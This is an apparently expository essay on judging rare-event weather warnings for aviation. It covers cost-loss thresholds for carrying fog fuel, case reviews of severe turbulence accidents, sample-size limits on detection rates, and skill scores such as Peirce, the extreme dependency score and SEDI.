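The fraction *C*/*L* is the cost-loss ratio. If the fuel costs $500 and the loss would be $20,000, the ratio is 0.025, and the airline should load the fuel whenever the chance of fog is above 2.5%. At exactly 2.5%, 39 loads in 40 would be unnecessary, but the airline would still break even. The rule works only with calibrated probabilities, like the corrected ones from SALAMA.

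Keith and Mason, in *The Value in Probabilities for Aerodrome Forecasts*, derived the same rule from the costs of the two errors. A false alarm costs *C*. A miss costs *L* − *C*, because the airline would have paid *C* for the fuel even with a correct forecast. If *R* is the false alarm cost divided by the miss cost, the best threshold is *R*/(1 + *R*), which simplifies to *C*/*L*.

Qantas provided actual costs. For a flight from Singapore to Melbourne, a false alarm cost $1,390 and a miss $10,535, so the best threshold for carrying extra fuel was an 11.7% chance of fog. For a short flight from Sydney to Melbourne, it was 0.8%. If both aircraft were due at the same time and the chance of fog was 5%, only the Sydney flight should have carried extra fuel.

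Melbourne's forecasters did not know which flight they were writing for. Keith and Mason asked them how likely they thought poor weather was each time they wrote a forecast, and estimated that the forecasters included poor weather when they thought it was at least 2% likely. That threshold was too cautious for the Singapore flight and not cautious enough for the Sydney one.

The same rule applies to the choice between Adelaide's forecasts. The airport forecast gives 12 more hits and 773 more false alarms, so an airline that follows it carries extra fuel 785 more times. That makes it the cheaper forecast for an airline with a cost-loss ratio below 12/785, or about 1.5%.

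### Relative economic value

Relative economic value measures how much a forecast saves a particular user. The comparison is with the best the user could do without a forecast, which is either to act every time or never to act, whichever is cheaper:

value = (expense without a forecast − expense with the forecast) / (expense without a forecast − expense with a perfect forecast)

A perfect forecast has a value of 1, one that saves nothing has a value of 0, and one that costs more to follow than to ignore has a negative value.

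Take an invented airline with 10,000 flights, 1% of which arrive to find fog. Carrying extra fuel costs $500 and meeting fog without it costs $20,000. The forecast has a POD of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.05, so it produces 80 hits, 20 misses and 495 false alarms. The airline's options are:

| Policy | Fuel | Losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never load extra fuel | 0 | 100 × $20,000 | $2,000,000 |
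| Always load it | 10,000 × $500 | 0 | $5,000,000 |
| Follow the forecast | 575 × $500 | 20 × $20,000 | $687,500 |
| Follow a perfect forecast | 100 × $500 | 0 | $50,000 |

Never loading extra fuel is the cheaper of the two fixed policies, so it is the baseline for the forecast's value, which is (2,000,000 − 687,500) / (2,000,000 − 50,000), or 0.67. The forecast provides two-thirds of the possible saving even though 86% of its warnings are false.

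The value changes if the cost of the fuel changes, although the forecast and the weather stay the same:

| Cost of extra fuel | *C*/*L* | Cheaper fixed policy | Value of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 0.001 | always load | −1.07 |
| $100 | 0.005 | always load | 0.55 |
| $200 | 0.01 | both equal | 0.75 |
| $500 | 0.025 | never load | 0.67 |
| $2,000 | 0.10 | never load | 0.25 |
| $4,000 | 0.20 | never load | −0.44 |

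The forecast becomes worthless when carrying extra fuel costs about $2,780, because *C*/*L* then equals the forecast's precision, 80/575, or 0.139. Fog follows 13.9% of warnings, which is too few to justify carrying the fuel at any higher cost.

The forecast is also worthless when carrying the extra fuel costs less than about $42. Of the 9,425 flights without a warning, 20 still meet fog, or 0.21%. If the cost-loss ratio, *C*/*L*, is lower than that, the airline should load the fuel even when the forecast is clear. The forecast's value is highest when the ratio equals the base rate, where it is 0.75, the same as the forecast's Peirce skill score.

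Keith and Mason's figures show that a real forecast can also have negative value. They put the base rate of poor weather at Melbourne at 2% and modelled the average cost of forecast errors for the Singapore flight, which was $231 per flight at the forecasters' threshold of 2%. Never loading extra fuel would have cost an average of $211 (2% of $10,535), so the forecasts had a value of about −0.10 for that flight. With a threshold of 11.7% and the same forecasting skill, the average cost would have fallen to $128 and the value would have been 0.39.

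### The fuel experiment at three American airports

Keith and Leyton (2007), in *An experiment to measure the value of statistical probability forecasts for airports*, tested the idea on about 7,500 American Airlines flights on 18 daily services to three US airports between April 2002 and May 2003. They used operating costs provided by the airline to calculate a separate threshold for each service.

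They then compared two ways to decide whether a flight should carry extra fuel. One applied the usual rules for alternates to the National Weather Service's official airport forecasts. The other used the probability that the cloud ceiling would be 2,000 feet or lower, or that visibility would be below three miles. Statistical equations calculated this probability from hourly weather observations at stations around the airport, early enough for the dispatcher to use it. The flight would carry extra fuel if the probability reached the threshold for that air service.

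A conference version, *An Experiment to Measure the Value of Statistical Probability Forecasts for Aerodromes*, gives the costs. Over the 14 months they came to $1,010,889 with the official forecasts and $583,928 with the probabilities, a reduction of 42%. All 18 services cost less with the probabilities, with savings that ranged from about $8,000 to $42,000 and averaged about $23,700. The paper calls this the saving "per flight", but it is the total for a daily service over 14 months. The average saving per departure was about $57.

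Keith and Leyton projected a saving of about $50 million a year across the whole airline. That assumes the 18 services represent 2,000 to 3,000 daily flights, most of them to airports with different weather. Part of the saving would also require a rule change, because an airline may add fuel in response to a small probability but cannot leave it out when the official forecast requires an alternate.

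They attribute the saving to a better balance of misses and false alarms for each service, "rather than more 'accurate' forecasts per se". The Melbourne results make this plausible, but the experiment could not separate the two explanations because it changed both the forecasting method and the thresholds. Applying one common threshold to the statistical forecasts would have shown how much of the saving came from tailoring the threshold to each service.

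The equations may also have had an advantage because they may have been fitted to data from the test period. Keith and Leyton developed them on observations from 1997 to July 2003, which include the test period, and the conference paper does not mention excluding those months. Simple equations fitted to many years of data would probably gain little from the overlap, but testing them on later flights would have removed the doubt.

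### Learned forecasts of low visibility

Machine learning can now produce such forecasts with little computing power. In *Physics-Informed Lightweight Machine Learning for Aviation Visibility Nowcasting Across Multiple Climatic Regimes*, Cerda Castillo (2025) trained a separate XGBoost model for each of 11 airports. Each model uses only the airport's own weather reports, and its inputs include current visibility, visibility one, three and six hours earlier, humidity, wind, pressure and recent cooling. This work extends an earlier fog model, described in *Geographic Transferability of Machine Learning Models for Short-Term Airport Fog Forecasting* (2025), that also uses low cloud cover and the temperature difference between the surface and the air above.

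The 2025 visibility models predict whether visibility will be below three miles, a broader event than fog, which includes heavy rain, snow and smoke. Cerda Castillo compared their three-hour forecasts with the official ones on later data at the natural base rate, 3.5% to 4.6% in the tests below:

| Airport and test period | Events | Official forecast: hits | Official forecast: false alarms | Learned model: hits | Learned model: false alarms |
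|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Santiago, 2024 | 307 | 93 | 197 | 274 | 667 |
| Chicago O'Hare, 2014–15 | 645 | 131 | 978 | 370 | 550 |
| New York Kennedy, 2014–15 | 719 | 207 | 977 | 538 | 710 |
| Atlanta, 2023–24 | 511 | 75 | 655 | 367 | 558 |

At the three US airports, the models had more hits and fewer false alarms, so by these figures they would be cheaper for any airline. At Santiago, the model had 181 more hits but also 470 more false alarms, so it would be cheaper only if the cost-loss ratio were below 181/651, or 0.28, as it would be for both of the Qantas flights to Melbourne.

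Cerda Castillo says the models treat false alarms and missed events as equally costly, but training gave each low-visibility case 10 to 15 times the weight of other cases. This weighting multiplies the odds in the model's output by roughly the same factor, so an output of 0.5, the warning threshold, corresponds to a true probability of about 6% to 9%. The warnings best suit an airline with a cost-loss ratio in that range, and a different threshold would suit other airlines better.

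The official forecasts had a POD of only 0.15 to 0.30 at these airports, compared with 0.87 at Adelaide in Wilson's study. How each study defined a warning could explain much of the difference. Wilson used the worst conditions in each forecast, including temporary spells. The newer paper does not explain how it treated temporary spells or a line such as "30% probability of fog". If it ignored them, it counted some fogs as misses even though crews had a warning. The counts for O'Hare and Kennedy are also oddly similar, with 978 and 977 false alarms and 514 and 512 misses. This could be chance, but someone should check the data.

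There is no comparison with persistence, which assumes that the present weather will continue. Keith and Mason found that persistence beat human forecasters for about the first two hours at Melbourne and the first four at Townsville. At Santiago, current visibility was the learned model's most important input, so many of its hits may be cases where visibility was already poor. Dispatchers care more about fog that is about to form, and scoring those cases separately would show how well the models predict it.

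The UK's Met Office now uses a type of random forest to produce operational forecasts of visibility probabilities. Grant and Evans (2026) report that the method improved a skill score for probability forecasts by 22% across all visibilities and by 9% for thresholds below 7.5 km. Fog means visibility below 1 km, so the gain for fog could be different. Airlines could apply the cost-loss rule directly to such forecasts if the fog probabilities are calibrated.

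### Lives, shared diversions and partial protection

The cost-loss rule requires a figure for *L*, and the worst possible loss is a crash. In the invented example, suppose that one in 100,000 unwarned arrivals in fog ended in a crash valued at $1 billion. This would add an average of $10,000 to *L*, raising it to $30,000 and lowering the threshold from 2.5% to 1.7%. But nobody knows the real crash rate. Even at the assumed rate, Adelaide's 15 unwarned arrivals a year would lead to an average of one crash in more than 6,000 years, so a single airport's records are too short to estimate it. Many people would also object to an airline deciding how much its passengers' lives are worth. A regulator can avoid leaving that decision to each airline by requiring a minimum amount of fuel.

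Fog also affects many flights at once. Wilson estimated that the worst episode at Adelaide coincided with more than 50 planned arrivals. When the Virgin crew headed for Mildura, the controller told them of four other aircraft due there at about the same time. Each diversion takes up airspace, runway time and parking, so the loss from one flight arriving without a fog warning may be larger when others divert too.

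Extra fuel may prevent only part of the loss, because a diverted flight still arrives late and in the wrong city, and fog can also reach the alternate. If the fuel prevents a fraction *r* of the loss, loading it saves *prL* on average, and the threshold for loading it rises to *C*/(*rL*). With *r* = 0.5, the invented airline should load extra fuel when the probability of fog reaches 5%, instead of 2.5%. The forecast would then save $512,500 instead of $1,312,500, and its value would drop from 0.67 to 0.54.

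Crews carrying extra fuel also need to know where they can divert. The ATSB's *Descent below minima landing incident highlights importance of operator risk controls* (2023) describes a Fokker 100 crew who landed at Paraburdoo in Western Australia in unforecast low cloud after three missed approaches, with fuel close to the minimum reserve. The crew did not have immediate access to weather information for alternate airports, and having it might have led them to divert.

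### Probabilities or one common warning

Probabilities are useful because no single yes-or-no forecast can suit both a flight with a threshold of 0.8% and one with a threshold of 11.7%. The 30% minimum in official forecasts makes this problem worse because it is far above both thresholds. On the night before the Mildura landings, forecasters thought there was a 20% chance of fog at Adelaide. If the Qantas flight from Sydney to Adelaide had costs like those of the Sydney to Melbourne service, that was ample reason to load more fuel, even allowing for the chance that any fog would clear before the flight arrived.

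*Optimization of value of aerodrome forecasts* (Keith, 2003) found forecasters' probability estimates reasonably reliable in trials at three Australian locations. At Melbourne the estimates tended to overstate the risk, but Keith and Mason calculated that, even without correction, a nominal threshold of 11.7% would have cut the average cost of errors on the Singapore flight from $231 to $135. Perfect calibration would have reduced it only slightly further, to $128.

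A common yes-or-no warning is easier to enforce than thresholds that airlines set themselves. A regulator can check whether a flight carried the required fuel, and an airline under financial pressure cannot quietly choose a higher threshold. Small airlines may not know their costs well enough to calculate a threshold. Probabilities also make it easier for people to dismiss a risk. More than two hours before the flight was due at Adelaide, Virgin's staff had a forecast with a 30% chance of fog, and they decided the crew did not need the forecast.

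A yes-or-no warning depends partly on the forecaster's attitude to risk. Keith and Mason found that this attitude differed significantly among forecasters in the same office, so the fuel a flight had to carry could depend on who was on duty. Having forecasters state a probability and then applying a published threshold to it would remove much of that variation.

A regulator could combine the two approaches by setting a probability, low enough to protect passengers, above which every flight must carry fuel for an alternate, and also publishing the probabilities below it. An airline with a lower cost-loss ratio could then load the fuel at a lower probability than the rule requires, but no airline could wait for a higher one. This would give up some of the savings that Keith and Leyton calculated, because flights with higher thresholds would still have to carry fuel that cost alone did not justify.

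## Severe turbulence accidents and the warnings that preceded them

The Virgin flight to Adelaide would count as warned of fog in Wilson's study, although the warning never reached the crew. Investigations of turbulence accidents also describe warnings that were issued but did not help the crew, and they often give the time of each message to the second. Most of the accidents below happened while a warning was in force, so a table of hits and misses would count them as hits.

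The usual official warning is a SIGMET (short for significant meteorological information), a notice of dangerous weather over a stated area and period. A convective SIGMET, the US version for thunderstorms, implies severe or greater turbulence, according to the NTSB.

### Hawaiian Airlines flight 35

On 18 December 2022, an Airbus A330 from Phoenix to Honolulu hit severe turbulence at 40,000 feet, about 65 nautical miles from Kahului on Maui. Four people suffered serious injuries and 20 suffered minor ones. accidents.app's *Aviation Accident Summary DCA23LA096*, which reproduces the NTSB's findings, gives the timeline:

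| Time before the turbulence | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7½ hours | The dispatcher discusses possible turbulence and isolated storm clouds near Honolulu |
| 2 hours 23 minutes | The dispatcher sends a SIGMET for thunderstorms hidden in other cloud, with tops to 38,000 feet |
| 7 minutes | The controller warns of "moderate to extreme precipitation and turbulence" in the next 40 miles |
| 6½ minutes | The controller tells the crew of another Hawaiian flight that cloud tops are at 41,000 feet, with moderate turbulence |
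| 36 seconds | The crew remark that a cloud ahead is moving fast but that they should clear most of it |
| About 20 seconds | The crew phone the lead flight attendant to expect bumps |

The aircraft's radar showed nothing, partly because it is less sensitive at high altitude. The crew flew on. Vertical acceleration then fell from 2.18 g to −0.98 g within two seconds, enough to throw anyone not wearing a seat belt into the ceiling. The seat belt sign was on, but the captain had made no announcement, and the lead flight attendant was still trying to phone her colleagues. Nine minutes earlier, a flight attendant had invited passengers to use the lavatories before landing. Insurance Journal (2024) describes a passenger who had gone to do so and hit the lavatory ceiling face first.

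The NTSB gave the probable cause as the crew's decision to fly over the storm despite having enough information to expect danger. The danger was probably less obvious at the time, since another Hawaiian flight had earlier reported smooth air at 40,000 feet. Of 21 pilot reports from the surrounding area that morning and early afternoon, only the accident flight's reported severe turbulence.

Even with such good records, the SIGMET is hard to score. It covered the aircraft's position on the map, so it counts as a hit if altitude is ignored. But the aircraft was 2,000 feet above the forecast storm tops, so a researcher who counted only the air below them would record a miss. *Severe turbulence injures passengers near Hawai`i*, from CIMSS, a satellite research institute in Wisconsin, uses flight-tracking data to show that the crew's pilot report gave the wrong altitude, 36,000 feet, and a time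 about nine minutes too late. At the reported altitude, the SIGMET would be a hit under either rule.

### Singapore Airlines flight 321

On 21 May 2024, a Boeing 777 flying from London to Singapore hit severe turbulence at 37,000 feet over south-western Myanmar. Of the 229 people on board, one died, 56 were seriously injured and 23 had minor injuries. According to the final report by Singapore's Transport Safety Investigation Bureau (TSIB), *B777-300ER, 9V-SWM Turbulence Event over Myanmar* (2026), the forecast chart in the crew's briefing showed no clear-air turbulence over Myanmar, but it did show storm clouds from the south of the country to Singapore.

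Flights to Singapore normally cross such weather, so the chart gave the crew no specific place to avoid. Whether the chart counts as a hit depends on where the marked area began and on whether a forecast of storm clouds counts as a forecast of severe turbulence. TSIB does not mention a SIGMET in its account of the weather, so it is unclear whether one was in force.

The cloud that probably caused the turbulence grew from about 27,500 feet to 40,000 feet in ten minutes. The crew reported no storms on their radar displays and no cloud in their immediate path. Four other crews in Myanmar's airspace saw widespread cloud, used their radar to fly around storms, and met only light to moderate turbulence. None of them flew over the accident location, and all had a different model of radar. TSIB considers it likely that the 777's radar failed to display the weather. Another crew had reported such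 a failure on the same aircraft six days earlier. The radar's manufacturer tested the parts and found no evidence of one.

The aircraft began to shake at 07:49:23 UTC, while the cabin crew were preparing breakfast. The captain then switched on the seat belt sign. Seventeen seconds after the shaking began, the vertical acceleration fell from +1.35 g to −1.5 g in 0.6 seconds.

Leung, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis and Simulations for the Severe Turbulence Event Aloft Myanmar*, report that a neural network at the Hong Kong Observatory had highlighted the accident area in satellite images an hour before the accident. Its developers trained it to detect the ripples that storms create in the surrounding air, using satellite images matched with more than 750 pilot reports. A separate satellite product also gave at least a 50% probability of moderate or stronger turbulence in parts of the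 region an hour ahead, according to CIMSS's *Singapore Airlines Flight SQ321 encounters severe turbulence*.

These results are encouraging, but they come from looking back at a known accident. Neither source counts how often the same signals appear when aircraft meet no severe turbulence. Leung and colleagues also simulated the day with a detailed weather model, which produced scattered moderate turbulence but no severe turbulence at the accident location.

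### Two American accidents in July 2025

On 17 July 2025, an Endeavor Air jet descending towards Cincinnati flew through the top of a cumulus cloud and met severe turbulence at about 17,400 feet. The crew had seen the cloud, but their radar had not shown it as a moderate or severe return. Both flight attendants were checking the cabin and hit the floor, and a doctor later diagnosed a passenger with a serious injury. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* lists no active SIGMET, no lower-level weather advisory and no pilot report of significant turbulence, so the accident counts as a missed event under any scoring rule.

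On 30 July 2025, Delta flight 56 from Salt Lake City to Amsterdam met severe turbulence at 37,000 feet over Wyoming. It was inside an area with a convective SIGMET for storms reaching above 45,000 feet, but the crew's weather app had rated the predicted turbulence "in the green", and the captain had turned off the seat belt sign. The crew asked to turn right around some growing clouds. The controller suggested turning left instead, and the crew agreed after checking the radar and the horizon. An updraught then lifted the aircraft 1,000 feet in about 20 seconds.

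Seven of the ten cabin crew were injured, two seriously, and 18 passengers went to hospital for assessment. The SIGMET would count as a hit and the app's forecast probably as a miss, so the flight's place in the table depends on which one is being evaluated. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2025) leaves open whether the crew had seen the SIGMET.

### Warnings that never reached the cockpit

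*Severe Turbulence Encounter* (UK Flight Safety Committee, 2026) summarises an NTSB investigation of a Boeing 737 that met severe turbulence among hidden thunderstorms. Forecasters had issued an advisory about the risk, but it did not reach the crew. The controller could see the storms on radar but did not warn the crew. The controller was busy repeating messages in an already crowded sector because a fire had damaged a radio site and the weaker temporary transmitters had blind spots. A flight attendant and a passenger suffered serious injuries.

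In February 2024, severe turbulence seriously injured three flight attendants on United flight 1890 as it descended towards Newark. A SIGMET for thunderstorms was in force, according to AeroInside's *United B772 enroute on Feb 10th 2024, severe turbulence injures 16*. Three minutes before the encounter, another crew had reported moderate turbulence in the same area. The controller told investigators they had not heard the report, and it never reached the United crew, according to a CNN story carried by the Oregon television station KTVZ.

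Slow handling of pilot reports is a wider problem. The slides for *Preventing Turbulence-Related Injuries in Air Carrier Operations* (2024) describe controllers' procedures for these reports as time-consuming and nonstandardized, and recommend automatic tools to collect and distribute the reports.

### Three failures behind the same scores

The table sorts the six accidents by what went wrong, judging each warning by its area on the map:

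| Accident | Scored as | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Endeavor 4985 | Miss | Nobody issued a warning |
| Singapore 321 | Hit or miss, depending on the rule | The chart was too broad to steer by |
| Delta 56 | Hit for the SIGMET | The app showed little turbulence, and the SIGMET may not have reached the crew |
| Hawaiian 35 | Hit | The crew had the warning and flew on |
| United 1890 | Hit | The latest pilot report did not reach the crew |
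| Boeing 737 | Hit | The advisory did not reach the crew |

A better classifier might have helped the Endeavor crew, and a more precise one might have helped the Singapore crew. Neither would have helped the 737 crew without better delivery of warnings. For the Hawaiian flight, the remedy is mainly better training and changes to the airline's rules about flying over storms. An airline that looked only at the hits would not know which of these fixes to pay for.

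### Lead time and warned area

Suppose severe turbulence affects an area 20 km across. A warning for a 1,000 km wide region and a warning for a 50 km square both count as hits if they contain that area. An airliner flying 15 km a minute takes over an hour to cross the region and about three minutes to cross the square. A crew can easily fly around the square or keep everyone seated for three minutes, but they can't suspend cabin service for every region-wide warning, and a detour around the whole region would often be impractical.

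Four invented warning systems, each tested on the same ten severe events, show what POD leaves out:

| System | Hits | Share of airspace and time under warning | Hits expected by chance | Usual lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 100% | 10 | 12 hours |
| B | 9 | 40% | 4 | 3 hours |
| C | 7 | 2% | 0.2 | 20 minutes |
| D | 9 | 2% | 0.2 | 20 seconds |

System A has a perfect POD but no skill. As with alert duration at Hong Kong, the share under warning is close to the false positive rate, so subtracting it from POD gives roughly the Peirce skill score, which is 0 for A, 0.50 for B, 0.68 for C and 0.88 for D.

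D has the best score, but the Hawaiian accident shows that a crew can do little in 20 seconds, so most crews would be better off with C. A dispatcher choosing a route three hours before the flight reaches the area could use only A or B, and only B would help.

Developers should therefore publish the warned area and the lead time beside POD. They could, for example, calculate POD separately for warnings that arrived at least two minutes, 20 minutes and two hours before the event. They should measure lead time from when the crew or dispatcher receives the warning, because an advisory that never arrives provides no lead time.

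Long warnings can inflate lead times. The SIGMET for the Hawaiian flight was valid for about four hours, so an event in its last minute would have had a lead time of about four hours even if the forecasters had no idea when the turbulence would start. Publishing the usual duration of warnings makes such inflation easy to spot.

### How little ten events can prove

System D detected nine events out of ten. If its true POD is *p*, and the events are independent, the chance of at least nine hits is

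10*p*⁹(1 − *p*) + *p*¹⁰

The chance of nine or more hits in ten events falls to 2.5% when *p* is 0.555. The chance of nine hits or fewer is 1 − *p*¹⁰, which falls to 2.5% when *p* is 0.997. The 95% interval for POD therefore runs from about 55.5% to 99.7%, so the system could miss almost no events or more than four in ten.

A developer needs many more events to show that POD exceeds 90%, the minimum that the FAA sets for microburst radar. If the true POD were exactly 90%, the chance of 28 hits in a row would be 0.9²⁸, or 5.2%, and the chance of 29 would be 4.7%. Showing with 95% confidence that POD is above 90% therefore takes at least 29 independent events with no misses, or 46 with one miss.

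If one case in 10,000 is an event, collecting 29 events takes about 290,000 cases on average. An airline that flew 1,000 flights a day and counted each as a case would need almost ten months. Even then, a good system with a true POD of 95% would probably fail the test, because it has only a 23% chance of detecting all 29 events.

Encounters with the same storm are not independent, so the real requirement may be well above 290,000 cases.

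Accident records can't fill the gap because accidents are not a random sample of severe turbulence. Leung and colleagues cite NTSB figures of 152 turbulence accidents from 2008 to 2022, or about ten a year, so 29 would accumulate in about three years. But when a warning prevents an accident, there is no accident to record, so a POD calculated from the records would describe only the warnings that did not prevent harm.

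### Pooling moderate and severe turbulence

Researchers often combine moderate and severe turbulence to get enough events. In the Delta sensor data that Williams used, lowering the eddy dissipation rate threshold from 0.3 to 0.2 gave nearly seven times as many events. Having more events narrows the confidence intervals, but the scores then measure how well a classifier predicts the combined category rather than severe turbulence alone.

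Suppose a classifier detects 85 of 90 moderate events and 4 of 10 severe ones. Its pooled POD is 89%, with a 95% interval from about 81% to 94%. For severe turbulence alone, the POD is 40%, with an interval from about 12% to 74%. The pooled figure looks precise and reassuring because 90 of the 100 events are moderate. It would still be 85% if the classifier missed every severe event.

Scoring a classifier on moderate and severe turbulence together can still be useful. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* on Southwest flight 3508 describes a serious injury in moderate turbulence in June 2025, and a cabin crew deciding whether to put the carts away needs warning of both. But an airline deciding whether a classifier can prevent the most violent encounters needs the severe events scored separately, even if the confidence interval is wide. Training a model on the pooled events is less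 of a problem, since the conditions that cause moderate turbulence may also help it detect severe turbulence.

### What case reviews can add

A case review can find faults that no score would reveal, although it can't estimate POD. TSIB identified a possible radar fault from the records of flight 321, one that gives the crew no error message. It could not confirm the fault because the aircraft did not record its weather displays, and it has recommended that the manufacturer develop a way to save the display images.

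Reviewers of a warning system could record when each warning went out, how large an area it covered, when it reached the crew and what they did next. Ten such reviews would still give a very uncertain estimate of POD. But if the warnings reached the crew in only two of the ten cases, the airline would have good reason to fix delivery before paying for a better model.

Reviewing only accidents invites hindsight, because a cloud or a highlighted patch on a satellite image looks more important once people know what happened there. Reviewers should also examine a random sample of flights that crossed similar warnings without harm, and ideally judge the forecasts before learning the outcome. The four other aircraft over Myanmar provide a useful comparison. Their crews met widespread storms on the same day, saw them on radar and turned away, so reviewers have reason to examine the radar display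 as well as the forecast.

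## Rainfall forecasts at Eskdalemuir and the choice of score for rare events

The turbulence accidents were too few to measure even a POD with any precision. With thousands of cases, the difficulty is choosing among many scores, which can disagree about which forecasts are better. Ordinary rain is convenient for studying this because a single gauge provides a long record, and researchers can make the event as rare as they like by raising the amount of rain required to count as an event.

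### Six years of rain at one gauge

Stephenson, Casati and colleagues (2008), in *The extreme dependency score*, examined 6,266 rainfall forecasts for Eskdalemuir, an observatory in Scotland, from 1998 to 2003. Each forecast came from a Met Office weather model with a 12 km grid and gave the rain expected over the next six hours. For comparison, they also scored random forecasts and persistence forecasts, which repeat the amount that fell in the previous six hours.

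The gauge recorded no rain in 49% of the periods, but the model forecast no rain in only 37%. Using the same rain threshold for forecasts and observations would have mixed this bias with the model's ability to pick out the wettest periods, so the researchers ranked the two separately. At a base rate of 10%, an event was one of the wettest 10% of observed periods (more than about 5 mm), and a warning was one of the wettest 10% of forecasts. There were then as many warnings as events, and therefore as many misses as false alarms.

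POD fell at a fairly steady rate as the event became rarer. With each tenfold drop in the base rate, POD fell to about 62% of its previous value for the Met Office forecasts, 33% for persistence and 10% for random forecasts. The table applies the Met Office and persistence figures to three base rates. Its last two rows are extrapolated, since 0.1% of the record is only about six periods.

| Base rate | Forecast | POD | Accuracy | CSI | Peirce skill score |
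|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Met Office | 0.62 | 92.3% | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| 10% | Persistence | 0.33 | 86.6% | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| 1% | Met Office | 0.38 | 98.8% | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| 1% | Persistence | 0.11 | 98.2% | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| 0.1% | Met Office | 0.23 | 99.8% | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| 0.1% | Persistence | 0.04 | 99.8% | 0.02 | 0.04 |

As events become rarer, accuracy approaches 100% for both good and poor forecasts, so it no longer distinguishes between them. CSI and the Peirce score fall towards zero for both, which Stephenson and colleagues argue gives the misleading impression that nobody can forecast rare events with skill.

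The scores fall toward zero as events become rarer because POD does. When events are rare and warnings are no more common than events, the false positive rate is tiny, so the Peirce score is almost the same as POD. When misses and false alarms are equal in number, CSI is POD / (2 − POD), which goes to zero as POD does. A forecasting system could in principle keep a constant POD however rare the event became, but the researchers knew of no documented case in meteorology.

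The odds ratio, which is hits times correct negatives divided by misses times false alarms, moves the other way. For the Met Office rows it rises from 36 to 97 to about 400. Other researchers saw a similar rise in 2004 and concluded that heavy rain is easier to forecast than light rain. That is physically plausible, since heavy rain often comes from storms that a model can predict, while light rain can fall almost at random. But the Peirce score falls for the same forecasts, so the trend in one score is not enough to show which is easier to forecast.

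The falling Peirce score isn't wrong, because the forecasts really do catch a smaller share of the rarest events. It just makes a slow decline hard to tell from a fast one. Stephenson and colleagues proposed the extreme dependency score to measure the rate of decline:

extreme dependency score = 2 ln(events / cases) / ln(hits / cases) − 1

The score is 1 for perfect forecasts and 0 for random ones that warn as often as events occur. At Eskdalemuir, it settled near 0.65 for the Met Office and 0.35 for persistence as the threshold rose. Its serious flaw is that it ignores false alarms, so a forecaster who always warned would score 1.

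### Three more scores for Finley's forecasts

Ferro and Stephenson (2011), in *Extremal Dependence Indices*, repaired this flaw with the symmetric extremal dependence index (SEDI). It uses only the POD, written *H* here, and the false positive rate, *F*. With *A* = *F*(1 − *H*) and *B* = *H*(1 − *F*),

SEDI = (ln *A* − ln *B*) / (ln *A* + ln *B*)

The top line is the logarithm of the odds ratio with its sign reversed, and the bottom line keeps the result between −1 and 1. For Finley's tornado forecasts, *H* is 0.549 and *F* is 0.0262, so *A* is 0.0118, *B* is 0.535 and

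SEDI = (−4.44 + 0.63) / (−4.44 − 0.63) = 0.75

Two older scores subtract what a forecaster would get right by luck. The equitable threat score removes from the CSI the 1.8 hits that Finley could have expected from random warnings:

equitable threat score = (hits − chance hits) / (hits + misses + false alarms − chance hits) = 26.2 / 121.2 = 0.22

The Heidke skill score does the same for accuracy. The random warnings would have made 2,655.6 cases correct, counting both hits and correct negatives, and Finley had 2,708:

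Heidke skill score = (correct − correct by chance) / (cases − correct by chance) = 52.4 / 147.4 = 0.36

The Heidke score equals 2*E* / (1 + *E*), where *E* is the equitable threat score, so the two scores always rank forecasts in the same order and reporting both adds no information.

Finley's forecasts get 0.22, 0.36, 0.52 (Peirce) or 0.75 (SEDI), depending on the score used. On all four scales, random forecasts get about 0 and perfect ones get or approach 1. Saying that a classifier has "a skill of 0.5" therefore means little without naming the score.

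### Base rates, random warnings and hedging

Three properties come up repeatedly in arguments over these scores. The first is dependence on the base rate. Ferro and Stephenson give an example with two periods of 1,000 cases each. The forecasting system has a POD of 0.55 and a false positive rate of 0.05 in both, but events are three times as common in the second period:

| | 100 events | 300 events |
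|---|---|---|
| Hits | 55 | 165 |
| Misses | 45 | 135 |
| False alarms | 45 | 35 |
| CSI | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| Equitable threat score | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Heidke skill score | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Peirce skill score | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| SEDI | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Someone tracking CSI would think the forecasts had improved. SEDI, like the Peirce score, stays the same because it depends only on POD and the false positive rate. Both scores can still change with the seasons, because summer storms may be harder to forecast than winter ones, not just more or less common.

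The second property is equitability, which means that all random forecasts, and all constant ones such as "always warn", have the same expected score. CSI is not equitable. If 10% of cases are events, a forecaster with no information can expect a CSI of about 0.05 by warning at random in 10% of cases, and 0.10 by always warning. The expected Peirce score is 0 for both strategies. Despite its name, the equitable threat score is exactly equitable only as the sample size approaches infinity.

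Taggart and Loveday (2026), in *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour*, object to the common statement that equitable scores give all "unskillful" forecasts the same result. A constant forecast of 2% for an event that happens 2% of the time is at least calibrated, whereas a constant forecast of 90% is not. They prefer to say that such forecasts have "no discrimination", meaning that the forecasts do not separate events from non-events.

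The third property is resistance to hedging, which means raising a score by issuing a forecast that differs from what the forecaster believes. Suppose Finley had tossed a coin for each of his 100 tornado warnings and withdrawn the warnings that came up tails. On average he would have had 14 hits and 36 false alarms, and his accuracy would have risen from 96.6% to 97.4%. His Peirce score, which resists this kind of hedging, would have fallen from 0.52 to 0.26.

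Hedging is harder to define for yes-or-no forecasts than for probabilities. A forecaster who thinks there is a 10% chance of a tornado does not fully believe either "yes" or "no", so whether the forecast is hedged depends on the rule for turning the 10% into one of them. Ferro and Stephenson point out that, for any score of yes-or-no forecasts, the best strategy is to warn when the probability exceeds some threshold. If an employer says to warn above 50% but pays a bonus for a high Peirce score, the forecaster has a reason to ignore the instruction.

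### The cost ratio implied by a score

We can find the best probability threshold by asking whether one more warning would raise the score. Let *q* be the calibrated probability of an event in the case at hand, and let π be the base rate.

For the Peirce score, the extra warning raises POD by *q* / events on average and raises the false positive rate by (1 − *q*) / non-events. The score improves if the first is larger, which means that

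*q* / π > (1 − *q*) / (1 − π)

This is true if *q* > π, so the Peirce score is highest when the forecaster warns every time the probability of the event is above the base rate.

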